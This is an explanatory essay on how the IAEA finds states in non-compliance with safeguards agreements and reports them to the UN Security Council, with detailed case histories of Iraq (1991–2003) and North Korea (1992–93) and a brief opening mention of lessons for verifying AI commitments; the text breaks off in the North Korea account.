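# How the IAEA finds states in non-compliance and reports them to the Security Council, and what this implies for AI inspections

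## The rule: Article XII.C and the safeguards agreements

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna. Its founding treaty, the IAEA Statute, opened for signature in October 1956 and took effect in 1957. The agency promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checks that states which have renounced nuclear weapons do not use their nuclear material to make them. These checks, called safeguards, include accounting for nuclear material, monitoring with seals and instruments, and on-site inspections.

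Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, when a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the agency's Board of Governors calls on it to remedy the breach and reports it to the United Nations Security Council. Trevor Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, judged that the IAEA had more experience of such cases than all other multilateral arms control bodies combined, which makes its record useful outside the nuclear field. Governments that wanted an international body to check commitments about artificial intelligence (AI) would have to give it the legal power to enter sites, test models or examine records, and decide what happens to a party that refuses.

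### What a state promises

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons undertake not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards. Each of these states concludes a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency. The terms come from a model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. The model lists what "the Agreement should provide", and a state takes on the duty only when it signs its own version. In Iran's agreement, for instance, the corresponding line begins "The Government of Iran undertakes".

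The state's central promise is to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all peaceful nuclear activities on its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. The sole purpose of safeguards is to verify that the material has not been diverted, meaning used for a forbidden purpose, above all for weapons. The state must run a national system of accounting for its nuclear material. It must send the IAEA a first inventory within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, and report later changes on a similar monthly schedule. If material may have gone missing, it must send a special report without delay. It must also give the IAEA design information about its facilities and take the steps inspectors need to do their work.

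The IAEA has both the right and the duty to check that a state's declarations are correct and complete, according to UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute. Completeness is harder to check because the agency must look for things the state has not declared.

The model agreement gives inspectors narrower access than the Statute, whose Article XII.A grants "access at all times to all places and data" that the safeguards require. On routine inspections, inspectors may go only to the accounting records and to "strategic points" that the state and the agency have fixed in advance. The state normally gets 24 hours' or a week's notice, depending on the facility, though the agency may make some routine visits unannounced. The state may also reject individual inspectors and send its own officials to accompany the others.

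If the IAEA doesn't have enough information to do its task, it can ask for a special inspection, which may reach places that routine inspections do not. Under the model agreement, the two sides consult first, and the agency obtains the extra access "in agreement with the State". If they cannot agree, the question goes to the Board of Governors, the agency's policy-making body, or to arbitration. A state can therefore delay a special inspection by disagreeing with it, and what the agency can do about that depends on the Board. The Additional Protocol, a further agreement, gives the agency more information and wider access, but only in states that choose to join it.

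A later agreement can reduce the inspectors' rights without reducing the Board's power to punish a breach. John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, explains in *IAEA safeguards* (2022) that the inspection rights in Article XII.A are "non-self-executing", meaning they take legal effect only as far as a particular agreement adopts them. The committee of states that negotiated the model agreement treated Article XII.C differently, as a set of powers that no agreement could reduce. The official records of the talks are closed, so Carlson relies on a review that American participants wrote in 1984. It is a second-hand source, though experts from other delegations checked it before it was final.

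### Who decides

The Board of Governors has 35 member states. The outgoing Board designates 13 of them for one-year terms. It chooses the ten IAEA members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" and the leading state of any region not represented among the ten. All five permanent members of the Security Council are prominent on the Board. The General Conference, in which every IAEA member has a seat, elects the other 22 for two-year terms under regional quotas, eleven each September. The eleven elected in 2025 include Jordan and Saudi Arabia (IAEA, 2025). The 2026 intake includes Brazil, Nigeria and Sweden, according to *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

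The Board's composition has been contentious since before the agency existed. Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, traces the Board's growth from 23 seats to 35 and the stalemate since 1999, when talks produced an amendment that is still not in force. As of September 2026, twelve member states belong to no regional group and so cannot sit on the Board.

Each member of the Board has one vote and none has a veto. Decisions need a simple majority of those present and voting, except on the budget, which needs two thirds. Two thirds of the members make a quorum, so 24 governors can hold a valid meeting, and if all of them vote, 13 can find a state in breach. Abstentions are not counted. The governors look for consensus first, in what people at the agency call the "Spirit of Vienna", and vote only if that fails. Findlay counted the votes on non-compliance from 1991 to 2011 and found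 that the number in favour fell from case to case. A thin majority has the same legal effect under the Statute as a unanimous vote, but it shows the accused state how many governments will support the finding.

According to NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, the Board generally meets five times a year, though it can meet whenever it chooses. Ordinary cases therefore move from one scheduled meeting to the next, with a report in June, another in September, and perhaps a resolution in November. The accused state may be a Board member. Even if it is not, the model agreement entitles it to take part when the Board discusses a question the state has raised about how to interpret its agreement.

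### Article XII.C, step by step

The procedure takes up a few sentences in the second half of the paragraph. Broken into its parts, it runs as follows.

1. The inspectors determine whether the state is complying, and they "shall report any non-compliance to the Director General", who is the head of the agency's staff.
2. The Director General "shall thereupon transmit the report to the Board of Governors".
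3. For any breach "which it finds to have occurred", the Board "shall call upon" the state to supply a remedy "forthwith".
4. The Board "shall report the non-compliance" to all IAEA members, to the Security Council and to the UN General Assembly.
5. If the state does not take "fully corrective action within a reasonable time", the Board may impose penalties of its own.

The only textual basis for the Board's role as judge is the phrase "which it finds to have occurred". Carlson, in *Defining Noncompliance*, reads these words as setting out a two-stage procedure, in which the inspectors report what they take to be a breach and the Board then decides whether the facts amount to one. Pierre Goldschmidt (2009), in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, lists the formal finding as a separate step and adds that the last three of his steps may happen in sequence or all at once.

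Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, reads the word "shall" in Article XII.C as making each step legally binding, so on paper a Board that has made a finding must report it. The article calls for prompt action by the Director General ("thereupon") and the accused state ("forthwith"), but it has no similar word for the Board. Carlson notes that the Statute sets no time limit for reporting a finding, so the Board can delay the formal report if it chooses. The General Conference cannot block the report, because Article V of the Statute exempts reports under Article XII.C from the conference approval that certain other reports to the United Nations need.

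The Statute describes little of what happens before the Board hears of a problem. Its drafters seem to have pictured an inspector who catches a state breaking the rules and reports it. Today the inspectors work with analysts who also use satellite images, open sources and intelligence from member states. All of them answer to a Deputy Director General for safeguards, a post that the Statute does not mention. When figures do not match or something looks odd, the safeguards department first tries to resolve it with the plant operator or the national authority. Every month the Deputy Director General gives the Director General a list of open discrepancies and anomalies, most of which turn out to have ordinary causes such as broken equipment.

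If a serious question remains after this, the Director General may call in the state's ambassador, write to a minister or travel to the capital, and may brief the Board orally before putting anything in writing. As the Carnegie Endowment (2011) pointed out, the Board's rules of procedure largely let the Director General decide what to report.

This practice doesn't fit the text well. Carlson says that under Article XII.C the inspectors, not the Director General, decide whether the facts warrant a finding, and that the Director General must pass their report on. Findlay thinks it was always unrealistic to expect the chief diplomat of an international organisation to behave like a post office. Carlson's reading fits the wording better, but officials act as Findlay describes. The practice is useful because a quiet settlement avoids embarrassing a state over an honest mistake, or the agency if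 its staff are wrong. But it also means that the Board sees only the cases that officials have chosen to bring or have failed to settle.

### The penalties in the agency's own hands

If the state does not correct its conduct, Article XII.C allows the Board to order that assistance from the agency or a member state be cut back or suspended, to call for the return of materials and equipment the state has received, or both. The article also provides for suspending the state from the rights and privileges of membership. Under Article XIX, the General Conference may do this only on the Board's recommendation, by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, and only if the member has "persistently violated" the Statute or an agreement under it.

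These sanctions reflect the role the drafters expected the agency to play. In the 1950s they expected it to act chiefly as a supplier, with members lodging nuclear fuel with it and the agency passing fuel and equipment on to states for approved projects. Article XII.C therefore refers throughout to "the recipient State or States" and to the conditions "of the project". The penalties had some force against a recipient, because whoever had supplied the fuel could stop supplying it and ask for it back. But the agency's main business became safeguards under the NPT, which apply to material wherever it came from. The penalties have less force against a state that has built its own enrichment plant, since it has little to return.

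Lawyers nonetheless read Article XII.C as covering all safeguards agreements. Article XII applies to "any Agency project, or other arrangement" in which the parties ask the agency to apply safeguards, and Carlson places NPT agreements under "other arrangement". The model agreement also cites Article XII.C, under which the Board may make reports and, "where applicable", take the other measures listed there.

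Even where the penalties apply, the Board has tended to skip them and go to the Security Council. Findlay attributes this reluctance to fear of retaliation, since a penalized state might leave the IAEA, and perhaps also the NPT and its safeguards agreement. The Statute lets a member withdraw by written notice, and a comprehensive safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state remains in the NPT. Suspension would also take away a state's say in the IAEA while leaving its safeguards duties unchanged, which would give an already hostile government one more reason to stop cooperating.

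### "Not able to verify": paragraphs 18 and 19

The model agreement never uses the word "non-compliance". It approaches the matter through two paragraphs that start from what the agency needs to know.

Under paragraph 18, if the Board decides, on a report from the Director General, that some action by the state is "essential and urgent" for verifying that there is no diversion, it can call on the state to act without delay. The Board does not have to accuse the state of anything first. The state cannot delay by starting a legal dispute over what the agreement means, because the call applies "irrespective of" any such proceedings. Paragraph 18 is therefore the natural way to get inspectors access, and the model agreement specifies it as the remedy when a state resists an urgent special inspection.

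Paragraph 19 covers cases where the facts are in doubt. Suppose a state keeps inspectors out of a building where they suspect undeclared plutonium. The inspectors cannot show that the plutonium is there, but under paragraph 19 the Board does not need them to. If it judges the agency "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", it "may make the reports provided for" in Article XII.C. The double negative is deliberate, and it shifts the risk of uncertainty from the agency to the state. According to the 1984 review, the negotiators thought a real case was unlikely to be clear-cut and wanted the Board to be able to act without a definitive finding. Carlson goes further, arguing that refusal to cooperate is itself sufficient ground for a finding, whatever the truth about diversion, a position that North Korea tested in 1993.

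The state gets some protection in return. Before it acts, the Board must weigh how much assurance the existing safeguards provide and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to supply reassurance. The negotiators did not want governments reported to the Security Council over minor matters. But if the state fails to reassure the Board, that failure becomes one more ground for the Board to act on. The state also cannot take the outcome to arbitration. The model agreement sends most disputes to a tribunal of three, but paragraph 22 expressly excludes disputes over a Board finding under paragraph 19.

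Paragraph 19 also applies to material that a state has hidden. It covers material "required to be safeguarded", and a comprehensive agreement requires safeguards on all nuclear material, declared or not. For a time, the agency's own glossary gave the removal of declared material from a safeguarded facility as an example of diversion, and some readers mistook the example for a definition.

The most disputed word in paragraph 19 is "may", where Article XII.C has "shall" at every step. Findlay thinks the safeguards agreements replace the apparent automaticity of the Statute with flexibility, so the Board can choose what counts as non-compliance and whether to report it. Carlson thinks "may" gives the Board a power it would otherwise lack, to report a mere inability to verify, and that the Board must still report non-compliance once it has found it. His reading fits the negotiating history and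 explains the purpose of the paragraph, which would add little if the Statute already covered everything. Carlson's reading also constrains the Board more, and the Board has not acted as if bound by it. The two provisions can be reconciled by applying Article XII.C to clear breaches and paragraph 19 to unclear ones, roughly as Carlson proposed in 2009.

A definition of non-compliance would settle part of this, but neither the Board nor the General Conference has agreed on one. The glossary, which the agency's staff wrote and which has no legal force, defines it as "a violation by a State of a safeguards agreement". That leaves open whether a late form is a violation in the same sense as a secret reactor. Carlson proposes "material breach", meaning a violation of something essential to the purpose of the agreement, and wants the IAEA and its members to work towards a common understanding.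 Findlay doubts that careful drafting would help much in the ambiguous cases, which cause the trouble. The Board had to draw the line without a definition in the cases of Romania, Libya, South Korea and Egypt.

### The other route to New York

A case can reach the Security Council under Article III.B.4 of the Statute as well as Article XII.C. Under Article III.B.4, the agency "shall notify" the Council if its work raises "questions that are within the competence of the Security Council". This requires neither a breach nor a finding of non-compliance. Findlay suggests it could apply to a breakdown of the safeguards system, a state's withdrawal from the NPT as a prelude to building weapons, or a case with strong suspicions but no conclusive evidence.

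The wording is as firm as Article XII.C's, but the condition is looser, since somebody must first judge that a question is one for the Council. This article assigns the duty to "the Agency" without naming the organ that makes this judgement. This route is politically easier for a Board that is worried about a state but divided over the word "non-compliance". It is also weaker, because it includes no statutory demand that the state remedy anything.

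### What the Security Council can do with a report

The Security Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A substantive resolution needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it, even if the other fourteen members support it. The same five states sit on the IAEA Board in Vienna, but they have no veto there.

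Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, once the Security Council has determined that there is a threat to the peace, it can order measures that bind every UN member, including the accused state. These range from a ban on trade in particular goods to a full economic embargo, and as a last resort the Council can authorise military force. It can also order a state to go beyond its safeguards agreement, for example by opening more sites to inspectors or giving up an activity that the agreement allows. The IAEA has no comparable power. It can find a state in non-compliance, call on it to comply, report it to the Council and withdraw assistance.

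But a report does not oblige the Council to act. The Statute binds the IAEA and its members, and it could not create a duty for an organ of the United Nations. Findlay describes a range of responses. The Council may ignore the case, as it did for some years with North Korea. It may issue a presidential statement, which expresses the members' shared view but is not binding. It may pass a resolution asking for cooperation, with or without invoking Chapter VII. Sanctions usually come later and in stages. The General Assembly also receives the report, but it can only make recommendations and normally takes no action. The duty in Article XII.C therefore ends when the report is delivered. Any coercive measure after that depends on the interests of the Council's fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members can veto it.

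Newspapers, diplomats and even Directors General often say that the Board "refers" a state to the Security Council. The Statute uses the word "report", and Findlay records that the looser usage has long irritated the agency's lawyers. His 2016 article goes slightly too far in claiming that the legal documents never speak of referring a case to the Board or the Council. The model agreement uses the word once, in paragraph 9, under which the Director General refers a state to the Board if it keeps rejecting proposed inspectors. The word is never used for the Board's reports to the Council.

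A Board that reports a state to the Council keeps working on the case, whereas "referring" the case would suggest handing it over. IAEA inspectors continue their work in the country if they can get in, the Director General continues reporting to the Board, and the Board can pass further resolutions whether or not the Council takes up the matter. If the Council does act, it usually asks the Director General to report to it regularly as well, and the IAEA then has to distinguish the state's obligations under its safeguards agreement from those under the Council's resolutions.

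## Iraq, 1991–2003: inspection rights backed by the Security Council from the start

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect in 1972. Until 1991 the Board of Governors had never found fault with its conduct. Twice a year IAEA inspectors went to the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre and checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne, who later led one of the inspection teams there, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that these areas took up not much more than a quarter of the site. The press had speculated for years about secret work, but the agency had no hard information, and its routine inspections did not cover the other buildings.

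Iraq was building a secret programme to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 until the material can fuel a reactor or, at high levels, a bomb. The programme became known because Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and lost the war that followed.

### Inspection as a condition of the ceasefire

On 3 April 1991 the Security Council set the terms of a permanent ceasefire in resolution 687. Acting under Chapter VII, it ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and to declare within 15 days what it had. It asked the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, to inspect Iraq's nuclear sites immediately and to plan the destruction or removal of anything usable for weapons. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), was responsible for the other weapons and could also designate sites for the nuclear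 inspectors to visit. The economic embargo would stay until Iraq had disarmed. Iraq accepted these terms on 6 April.

The inspectors' rights therefore came from the Council and went well beyond the safeguards agreement. In the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Ninety-Fifth Meeting* (1991), France's representative described them as a right of access to any place at any time, whether or not Iraq had declared the site.

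The Council also gave the task to the Director General rather than to the agency as a whole. Findlay explains this as an attempt to bypass the Board, on which Iraq held a seat. The United States in particular feared that Iraq and its supporters on the Board would interfere, especially in deciding whether Iraq was back in compliance. On 6 May Blix told the Board that the agency had to cooperate under its agreement with the United Nations, because the Council had acted under Chapter VII. The Board took note and asked him to keep it informed.

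### The convoy, June 1991

Iraq's first declaration, on 18 April, listed nothing nuclear. When the IAEA queried this, Iraq sent a second declaration admitting to some nuclear material and facilities. The first inspection team arrived in mid-May and found Tuwaitha in ruins. Somebody had stripped the buildings of equipment and, in one area, scattered debris to hide traces of earlier work. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed an electricity supply far too large for one.

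Soon after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs they had buried outside Tuwaitha. The discs were magnets for calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes by using a magnetic field to bend a beam of them. The United States had used the method in its wartime bomb project and then dropped it, so few people expected to see it again.

A second team, led by David Kay, went to find the magnets. On 23 and 25 June, Iraqi soldiers refused to let it inspect facilities at the Abu Ghraib barracks, where the equipment was stored. The American representative told the UN Security Council on 26 June that Iraqi crews had been clearing the site while the inspectors waited, and that at one point the team had to move aside to let heavy machinery in. By the time Iraq opened the barracks, the equipment was gone.

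On 28 June the inspectors arrived without notice at a military camp at Falluja, and soldiers again turned them away. According to Thorne, two inspectors then climbed a nearby water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit, and two others drove after it through village markets and onto a motorway. They found and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles, some with their loads only partly covered. According to the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1991), Iraqi troops fired into the air as the team was trying to take pictures.

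The Council condemned the refusals the same day, warned that any recurrence "would have serious consequences", and sent Blix, UNSCOM's chairman Rolf Ekéus and the UN's head of disarmament to Baghdad that evening. The IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991), a chronology that Blix prepared for the General Conference, reports that the three obtained general assurances but judged that Iraq's response on the equipment fell short of the Council's demands. A United Nations photograph shows inspectors some days later examining a truck from the convoy, on which they found nothing suspicious.

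By then, though, the pictures had made denial very difficult. On 7 July, two weeks after the first refusal, Iraq admitted to a large secret enrichment programme and disclosed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. Over the next days, a third team checked magnets that the Iraqi army had buried in the desert, some of them after failing to blow them up. Inspectors had found only an emptied barracks when they used their right of access at Abu Ghraib. They never got through the gate at Falluja, but they learned what they needed because they had come unannounced and could see the back of the camp.

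### The first finding of non-compliance

Blix reported to the Board that Iraq had broken the central promise of its agreement by keeping nuclear material out of safeguards. At a special meeting on 18 July, eleven days after Iraq's admission, the Board found Iraq in non-compliance, its first such finding against any state. The five permanent members of the Security Council had drafted the resolution together, and seventeen states sponsored it. It passed by 31 votes to one, with Iraq voting against and Cuba, Nigeria and Tunisia abstaining.

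In the resolution, the IAEA Board condemned Iraq, called on it to put all its nuclear material under safeguards "regardless of quantity or location", and told it to stop obstructing inspectors. It reported the breach under Article XII.C of the Statute and kept the agency's own penalties in reserve. These would have added little, because the agency had already suspended its technical cooperation with Iraq in August 1990 in response to the Council's embargo.

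The Security Council had been dealing with Iraq's weapons for more than three months when it received the report. Inspectors were already in the country under resolution 687, and the Council had responded to Iraq denying them access three weeks before the Board found Iraq in non-compliance. The finding therefore didn't gain inspectors any access.

The July resolution did have some legal use. On 15 August the Council adopted resolution 707, which declared Iraq in "material breach" of the ceasefire terms and demanded immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access for inspectors. It also found that Iraq had breached the NPT by violating its safeguards agreement. The Soviet governor told the Board in September that the July resolution had formed the basis for this finding. Resolution 707 also required Iraq to halt all nuclear activity, apart from the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and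 industry, until the Council determined that Iraq was complying with the Council's resolutions and the IAEA determined that it was complying with its safeguards agreement.

The second finding was much less formal. On 9 August Blix reported that Iraq had secretly produced and separated plutonium, using a reactor that agency inspectors had been visiting. The amount was about three grams, far too little for a weapon. At the Board's 12 September meeting, according to the IAEA's record, Germany's governor said that the agency might have exempted so small an amount if Iraq had declared it. Iraq called the reports guesswork and said it had now handed over everything. The chairman then proposed that the Board take note of Iraq's "further non-compliance" and ask Blix to report it. Iraq objected, the chairman noted the objection, and the Board agreed without a vote.

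At that meeting, Canada's governor argued that the Council had been able to agree on Iraq essentially because Iraq had been the aggressor in the war. Its defeat had given the inspections an authority that might be missing the next time a state broke its agreement. He also argued that the model safeguards agreement was not to blame, since Iraq had deliberately set out to evade it. The Board later moved away from this second view. Goldschmidt (2018), in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, traces the Model Additional Protocol of 1997 to the realisation that an ordinary agreement did not give inspectors the tools to check a state's declarations.

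### The car park, September 1991

The second confrontation was over documents. Acting on intelligence, Kay and a team of 44 entered two buildings in central Baghdad where Iraq had based its weapons design work, and found large quantities of documents that officials had left behind. According to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, the Iraqis took back one set, and the inspectors refused to give up a second. Iraq then refused to let the team leave the car park with it. The stand-off began on 24 September and lasted four days.

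In the United Nations' *Letter dated 24 September 1991 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1991), Iraq objected that the inspectors had exceeded their mandate by copying the personal files of industrial staff. The Council rejected this at once. In statements quoted in *A Chronology of Diminishing Response* (Saiontz, 1997), it declared the Special Commission the "sole judge" of which documents, sites and material were subject to inspection, and demanded that the team be allowed to leave with everything it had. This settled who decides whether a request falls within the inspectors' powers, which an ordinary safeguards agreement leaves open to argument.

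Meanwhile the inspectors lived in a bus and six cars, surrounded by Iraqi troops, as television broadcast the standoff worldwide. Stars and Stripes (1991) reported that they held lotteries for phone calls home. On 25 September the United States began moving Patriot anti-missile units to the Gulf, in case the Council ordered military escorts for the inspectors. The next day the Council accepted Iraq's proposal that the two sides inventory the documents together. Iraq let the team leave with the documents on 28 September.

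UNSCOM's chronology attributes the release to a Council statement that threatened enforcement action by its members. The inventory probably helped too, since it let Iraq end the dispute with something it had asked for, without the inspectors losing anything.

The papers included a progress report on the design of an implosion weapon, in which conventional explosives squeeze a nuclear core until it detonates. Payrolls and organisation charts showed a large and well-funded project. Iraq had told the agency that its nuclear work was peaceful. On 14 October it acknowledged that it had studied how to build a weapon, and a week later it admitted building a site called Al Atheer partly for that purpose.

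The episode also made it harder to dismiss Iraq's complaint that inspectors were passing information to national governments. Iraq's deputy prime minister called Kay a CIA agent. The inspectors had relied on national intelligence to find the documents, and according to the Los Angeles Times (1992), they reported their findings during the siege by satellite telephone directly to the US State Department, for which the UN later apologised.

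### How access wore away, 1992–1998

The inspectors had the same legal rights in 1998 as in 1991, but the response to Iraq's defiance changed. In July 1992 Iraq kept UNSCOM out of its Ministry of Agriculture for three weeks. The Council called this a material breach, but only the United States threatened force. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq*, a chronology of the inspections, describes a compromise that let inspectors in as long as none of them were British, French or American.

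In January 1993 Iraq barred UNSCOM's aircraft, then let them fly again after American missile strikes that Britain and France supported. The Council had warned of serious consequences but never met to endorse the strikes, and several coalition members privately doubted them. Saiontz points out that governments took the phrase "material breach" as permission for individual states to enforce the resolutions by military means. By his count, as of 1997, the Council had last used the phrase against Iraq in June 1993. When Iraq blocked inspectors in 1996, the Council passed resolution 1060, which demanded access but did not threaten consequences.

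Iraq's incentive to disarm also weakened. Under resolution 687, Iraq could expect the embargo to end once it had disarmed. In April 1997, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that the United States did not accept that disarmament would automatically lift sanctions, and implied that they would last as long as Saddam Hussein stayed in power.

This mattered especially in the nuclear case, because the inspectors there had nearly finished. The IAEA had shipped out the last of Iraq's highly enriched uranium in 1994. By 1997 Blix saw no significant gap between Iraq's account and the agency's own understanding, and he suggested informally to Council members that they could declare the nuclear goals met. The United States did not want to give other members an argument for lifting sanctions, and the nuclear issue stayed open. There was some reason for caution, because four years of almost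 unlimited legal access had not uncovered a crash programme, begun in 1990, to build a bomb within a year. Inspectors learned of it only after Saddam's son-in-law defected in August 1995.

In October 1997 five members of the Council, including China, France and Russia, abstained on a resolution demanding that Iraq cooperate. Within days Iraq ordered the American inspectors out. Russia negotiated their return in November, and in February 1998 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, made a deal with Iraq on visits to "presidential sites". But Iraq suspended cooperation with inspections on 5 August and stopped the monitoring as well at the end of October. In mid-November, with an attack imminent, it agreed to cooperate, but it then began obstructing the inspectors again. They withdrew on 16 December, hours before the United States and Britain began three days of air strikes, and Iraq refused to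 let them return.

Inspections under Iraq's old safeguards agreement continued because Iraq was still a party to the NPT, and in January 2000 an IAEA team visited a declared site. The agency made clear that such visits could not replace the inspections under resolution 687 or rule out secret work. Iraq honoured the old agreement while rejecting the Council's much wider demands, which suggests that the agreement required little of it.

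### Resolution 1441 and the war

In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC, and offered to suspend sanctions if Iraq cooperated. China, France and Russia abstained, and Iraq rejected the offer. The deadlock lasted almost three years. On 12 September 2002, President George W. Bush told the United Nations to enforce its resolutions and strongly implied that the United States would act if it did not. Four days later Iraq agreed to let inspectors return "without conditions".

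On 8 November 2002 the Council adopted resolution 1441, which found Iraq in continued violation and ordered it to submit a full new declaration and to cooperate immediately and actively. False statements combined with a failure to cooperate would be a further material breach. Inspections resumed on 27 November after a gap of nearly four years, according to an UNMOVIC working document.

Blix, who now headed UNMOVIC, had to decide how much obstruction would justify reporting a breach. Findlay recounts a television interview in which Blix said that if an Iraqi escort car had one flat tyre on the way to a site, it was an accident, but two or three might be serious. Asked where he drew the line, he joked, "Somewhere between one and two." He had a reason to avoid a real answer, since any threshold he named would have told Iraq how much obstruction it could get away with.

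Neither UNMOVIC nor the IAEA reported a material breach under resolution 1441, and the IAEA found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies still invaded on 20 March 2003, and the inspectors had to leave. American officials had argued since early 2002 that inspections could not guarantee disarmament while Saddam remained in power, and on that view good access could not have prevented the war. The threat of force had reopened Iraq's sites within days, after four years of resolutions had failed to do so, but the governments making the threat did not consider themselves bound by the inspectors' findings.

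After the invasion, the occupying powers kept the IAEA out, except for one operation in June 2003 to secure nuclear and radiological material. The Council ended the agency's special mandate in 2007 without declaring Iraq compliant. When American officials asked in 2009 how to close the case, the agency's legal adviser told them there was no set procedure. In March 2010 the Director General, Yukiya Amano, wrote to the Council praising Iraq's cooperation, and that December the Council lifted the remaining weapons-related sanctions. The Board never adopted a resolution declaring that the non-compliance it had found in 1991 had ended.

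## North Korea, 1992–2006: a refused special inspection and a withdrawal

The Security Council had ordered Iraq to admit inspectors after it lost a war, but North Korea had only signed an ordinary safeguards agreement. When North Korea refused access, the IAEA had to rely on that agreement, its own Statute and whatever support the Council chose to give.

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985. The treaty gave it 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement, but it took more than six years. As Findlay points out, it was in breach of the NPT before the first inspector arrived, and many governments assumed it had something to hide. In February 1992, shortly before the agreement took effect on 10 April, the Board of Governors reaffirmed the agency's right to make special inspections. Many observers took this partly as a warning to North Korea.

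### The samples that did not match

On 4 May 1992 North Korea sent the agency its initial report, the inventory that every new agreement requires. The report listed a nearly finished reprocessing plant, for chemically separating plutonium from used reactor fuel, at the Yongbyon nuclear centre. North Korea, which called it the Radiochemical Laboratory, declared that it had used the plant once, in 1990, to extract a small quantity of plutonium from damaged fuel rods from its 5-megawatt experimental reactor. Findlay writes that the initial report mentioned neither the plant nor the plutonium, but Hans Blix, the Director General, told the Security Council that it had listed both.

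Inspectors sampled the declared plutonium and the waste stored at the plant. Reprocessing leaves radioactive waste that still contains traces of plutonium. The mix of isotopes in plutonium depends on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor, so the traces in the waste should match the declared plutonium if both came from the same fuel.

The plutonium and the waste did not match, which suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown to the inspectors. The results also suggested several rounds of reprocessing, not one. In a briefing to the Security Council, which the IAEA (1993) later published, Blix compared the plutonium and the waste to two gloves from different pairs, which meant that there should be two more gloves somewhere.

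The agency could not tell from the samples whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. The difference mattered because North Korea could have asked the agency to exempt up to a kilogram of plutonium from safeguards, while a bomb takes several. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* (2012) later put the country's total stock at 30 to 50 kilograms, enough for at least half a dozen weapons.

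The waste offered the best chance of settling the question. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix told the Council that each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. A state that had secretly separated ten kilograms would have to store 2,000 cubic metres of waste.

### Two sites at Yongbyon

In September 1992 North Korea let agency officials visit a building near the reprocessing plant. Their hosts told them it had one storey, and the officials saw some military equipment inside. Satellite pictures taken during its construction later showed a lower storey that looked designed for nuclear waste and that landscaping had since hidden. Other pictures, from that autumn, showed a second site being buried. The road to it had been erased, and trees and shrubs had been planted on top. Its layout closely resembled that of the waste store at Tuwaitha, which the inspectors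 knew from Iraq.

Blix first tried to get back in informally. North Korea's minister of atomic energy, Choi Hak Gun, had earlier invited agency officials to see any site they liked, and Blix asked to use that invitation. He thought North Korea would accept a visit more easily than a special inspection, which the agency had never carried out at an undeclared site. Choi did not refuse when they met in Vienna at the end of November, but North Korea did not give permission.

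In January 1993 North Korea told a visiting IAEA delegation that it objected to inspection of the sites because they were military and the agency had learned about them from a third party, American intelligence. The delegation replied that the agency's own samples had cast doubt on North Korea's initial report, so it could not ignore information about where the missing waste might be. The samples strengthened the agency's position, because North Korea could have dismissed satellite pictures alone as a hostile state's invention.

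### Fifty-one days from request to finding

On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection. He asked for records that might explain the discrepancies and for access to both sites to take samples. Choi came to Vienna with a group of experts and supplied some data about the reactor, but he still offered no access.

The Board discussed the matter in closed session from 22 to 25 February. According to Findlay, the agency had never before shown its governors intelligence from a member state, and North Korea's ambassador called the pictures fake. Brazil, China, India and Russia had opposed directing North Korea to accept a special inspection, but the Board adopted a resolution without a vote. The Board declared access to the information and the two sites "essential and urgent", the wording of paragraph 18 of the model agreement, and gave Blix a month to report back. It did not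 accuse North Korea of non-compliance.

Blix proposed that a team arrive in Pyongyang on 16 March. The *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) reproduces the messages that followed. On 10 March Choi wrote that the United States and South Korea had resumed a joint military exercise, "Team Spirit", and that his country was in a "state of the semi-war" and could not consider receiving inspectors. Blix answered the same day that these circumstances did not suspend the safeguards agreement.

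On 12 March North Korea announced that it was withdrawing from the NPT to defend its "supreme interests". It argued that accepting the inspection would legitimise American espionage and lead to demands for one military site after another, and predicted that the United States would use a refusal to seek sanctions in the Security Council. Blix replied that withdrawal required three months' notice and that the agreement would stay in force until the withdrawal took effect. On 16 March Choi wrote that North Korea could not receive any inspection teams, which extended the refusal from two sites to the declared facilities as well.

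The Board met again on 18 March, confirmed that the agreement was in force, and asked Blix to report on 31 March. On 19 March Blix warned Choi that without access he would have to report non-compliance. He also offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets, provided that inspectors could still take their samples. On 30 March Choi said that North Korea was ready to consult about the agreement but would not discuss special inspections.

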